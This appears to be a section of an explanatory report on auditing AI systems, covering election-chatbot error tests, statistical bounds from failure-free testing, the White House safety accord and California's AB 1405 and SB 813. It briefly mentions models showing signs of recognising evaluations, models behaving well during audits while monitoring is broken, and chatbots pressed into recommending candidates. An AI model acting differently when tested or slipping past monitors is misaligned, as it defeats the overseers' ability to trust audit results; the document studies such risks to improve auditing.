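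To grade such answers, the testers need the correct rule for each state on the day of each answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), which reports another election test, treats writing the prompts, establishing the correct answers and coding the responses as three separate steps. An auditor can make mistakes at any step. For instance, a grader with an outdated list of deadlines will mark a correct answer as an error.

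#### Averages and repeated questions

The seven products varied widely around the average of 13.9%. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The overall average greatly understates the risk for someone who uses only Claude, just as the pooled pymetrics ratio did not describe any particular job.

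On the same assumption, Claude and Copilot produced about 60% of all the wrong or outdated answers. But IFPG attributes three-quarters of the "clear errors" to them, so "clear errors" is probably a narrower category than wrong or outdated answers. Treating the two categories as the same would give a misleading comparison of the chatbots.

The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. Spread evenly, 151,872 answers would be about 344 for each combination of chatbot and race, and many of them must be answers to the same or similar questions. If a chatbot gives the same wrong deadline for Michigan 50 times, the testers have found only one fault. Repeating questions helps measure how consistently a chatbot makes a mistake, but asking new ones would better show how many different mistakes it makes.

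#### Whether the test measured the product people use

In the original NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, through which programmers send requests to a model from their own software. It said some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

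The objection is reasonable in principle, because a company can give its public chatbot instructions, searches and official data that programmers using its developer interface do not automatically get. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. OpenAI describes this as a feature of ChatGPT, so a test through its developer interface might miss it.

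The dispute is easy to settle with a matched test. The auditor sends the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and compares the answers. Suppose 400 questions give these results:

| | Right on the website | Wrong on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Right through the developer interface | 250 | 20 |
| Wrong through the developer interface | 50 | 80 |

The error rate is 32.5% through the developer interface and 25% on the website. For the 70 questions that only one of the two answered correctly, $z$ is $(50-20)/\sqrt{70}$, or about 3.6, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. This example would support both Anthropic's claim that the interface matters and IFPG's claim that the public product is often wrong. Readers need both error rates because "comparable" could describe a gap of this size or no gap at all.

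Meta made a similar objection after an earlier test that also used developer interfaces. Experts in that test rated half of the answers inaccurate, as the testers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun. Meta's Llama 2 had described a nonexistent service that let Californians vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. But developers build products for the public, so such a test can reveal faults that those products may inherit. The results just shouldn't be reported under the name of a chatbot that the testers did not use.

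OpenAI's announcement raises a second problem because October's figure may combine two versions of ChatGPT. Suppose the testers asked the same number of questions on each of the first 25 days, and the error rate was 12% through the 19th and 4% from the 20th. The average would be about 10%, the published figure, though neither version had that error rate. OpenAI's new data may not have reduced errors that much, since Schaul and Duncan found significant errors despite the partnerships that OpenAI and Anthropic had advertised. Publishing daily or weekly error rates would let readers check.

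#### Why other tests found different error rates

Other tests that autumn produced quite different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. In The Washington Post's test, chatbots failed to identify the congressional district in 48% of cases.

| Test | What the testers counted | Share |
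|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October | Wrong or outdated answers on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| IFPG, October | Answers with errors that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Study reported by Nix, September | Incomplete or outdated answers on voting | Nearly a third |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | Failure to give an address's congressional district | 48% |

An answer that gives the right registration deadline but leaves out the identity requirement could count as incomplete in one test and correct in another, so these figures don't show that chatbots improved between September and October, or that any of the testers made a mistake. Unless someone fixes the criterion beforehand, a company could truthfully advertise whichever figure it liked best.

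### What 3,000 tests without a failure can show

For voting questions, errors were common enough to count. For rarer and more serious failures, an auditor may run thousands of tests and see none. If the system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

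With 3,000 tests the bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would probably have seen at least one failure.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day that this allows, at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

A bound of 0.1% might be good enough for wrong polling station opening times, but it would offer little reassurance about an agent breaking into a hospital's computers. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would go unseen in 3,000 tests about 74% of the time, but a popular service would produce it every day.

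The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor asks 100 questions 30 times each, and the system always answers a given question the same way, the 3,000 tests give no more information than 100 would. The bound is then about 3%, thirty times higher.

The upper limit also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the auditor asks all 3,000 questions in English, but a tenth of users write in Spanish and get a harmful answer 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the supposed limit. This is realistic, because IFPG found significant gaps between English and Spanish answers. Vohra and Ravikiran also found, using matched job applications, that some models show signs of recognising evaluations, which weakens any inference from a test to ordinary use.

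An auditor can instead deliberately search for failures. NPR pressed five chatbots for lists of candidates to vote for, and four provided them, according to Bot Mutiny. This is much more efficient than random sampling at showing that a failure is possible, and it is the right method if the concern is a user who will keep rewording a request. But it can't show how often ordinary voters receive such a list. An unsuccessful search also doesn't produce a bound like the one above, because the result depends on how skilled and persistent the searchers were.

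### What the White House accord asks auditors to check

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of their most advanced models. Mascellino describes its four layers. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Second, an internal team checks that these controls operate as intended. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

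The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

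The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. They can spend the first weeks learning how a company's systems work, so the early start is not necessarily a mistake. But an auditor that helped write the standards would then be judging its own work. Because the standards are "internal", each company could apparently write its own, though the signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones.

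It is also unclear what the auditors should measure. In the accord, they assess whether the controls work, while in the December statement, the companies hire them "to monitor model safety". A company's controls could work as planned on a model that was still dangerous, because nobody had designed a control for that danger. A model might also behave well during an audit even though the company's monitoring was broken.

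Under the narrower reading, an auditor could still test behaviour. Suppose a company has software meant to detect an agent trying to reach a forbidden server. If the auditor plants 200 such attempts and the software catches 190, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 91% to 98%, at least for attempts like those planted. This would be far better evidence than a policy saying that the company monitors its agents. The accord seems to allow either kind of evidence, so which kind auditors collect will depend largely on their contracts with the companies.

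The signatories can't be fined for missing these deadlines, because the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about the people who audit AI. Both define a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law.

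From 1 January 2029, the first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or carrying out a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A person, partnership or corporation can register by providing contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits against and a description of its procedures. The law doesn't require an examination, but the people on each audit must together have the necessary skills. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's rules.

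Registered auditors can't audit work they designed or seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version of the law would also have banned them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards, so the final law does less to discourage auditors from pleasing a possible future employer.

The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a more selective status, "independent verification organization", which the agency will be able to give to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must develop the criteria for choosing these organisations by 1 January 2028. The organisations may charge the companies they assess, but their payment can't depend on the result.

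#### Who sets the criteria

California considered a much stronger role for the state. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for safety. The enacted text does not include this commission, although GovBuddy's summary still mentions it.

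Under the enacted law, the agency sets criteria for auditors, and applicants propose their own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies". The agency will see these proposals before it designates anyone, which provides some protection against useless tests. But two organisations could measure different things in the same chatbot and both keep their designation. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but there may be few such standards for general-purpose systems.

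Sometimes the audited company will effectively set the criterion. Another California law already requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor checking compliance would compare the company's conduct with the company's own framework.

#### Documents or behaviour

Neither law requires an auditor to run the model. An AB 1405 audit report must state, among other things, whether the company has followed its internal safety protocols within the scope of the audit, which an auditor could determine mostly from records and interviews. The word "systems" in the definition also allows for behavioural tests, such as tests of a filter meant to block instructions for making weapons. SB 813 gives more support for testing, since the agency must consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of a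 model "in operation", but the organisation still chooses the method.

The two laws also do not require anyone to have an audit. SB 813 explicitly does not require a developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit. But it gives developers an incentive to do so, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. For a company that expects to be sued, this could be more valuable than being able to advertise that it passed an audit.

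### Auditing before standards exist

Citizen Portal, which covers government meetings, reported that opponents of AB 1405 urged legislators at a hearing to develop objective standards and professional oversight for auditors before creating a registry. Without a standard, auditors may compete for clients by offering easy tests, as Lam and colleagues warned about audits of hiring systems. The public may also read "independently audited" as "safe", even if the auditor only confirmed that the company had a safety team.

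Early choices about audit methods can also be hard to undo. When the California agency writes its criteria, it must consider existing practices, including those published by auditors and AI developers. If the first audits consist mainly of interviews and document checks, these could become the accepted method before anyone has shown that they detect dangerous behaviour.

Supporters of starting now can reply that the systems are already in use and pose risks before standards are ready. When the governor signed SB 813, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, argued that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for later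 audit requirements. On this view, a state that waits for perfect criteria will have no trained auditors when it adopts them. The EU's experience makes this worry credible, since its standards bodies missed two deadlines and the EU then delayed its rules for hiring tools.

Practice can also show what a standard needs to cover, even before an official one exists. Gerchick and colleagues could determine how much demographic data was missing from New York's audits only because employers had published the audits. The disagreement over Claude's developer interface gives future testers a good reason to specify which version of a product they test.

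The case for starting early seems stronger, provided that auditors report what they measured and don't call a system safe. But others can learn from early audits only if they can read them. AB 1405 requires auditors to report the gaps in their evidence to the company they audited, and under the White House accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. If those reports stay private, each company's auditor could repeat the same mistakes without anyone outside noticing.
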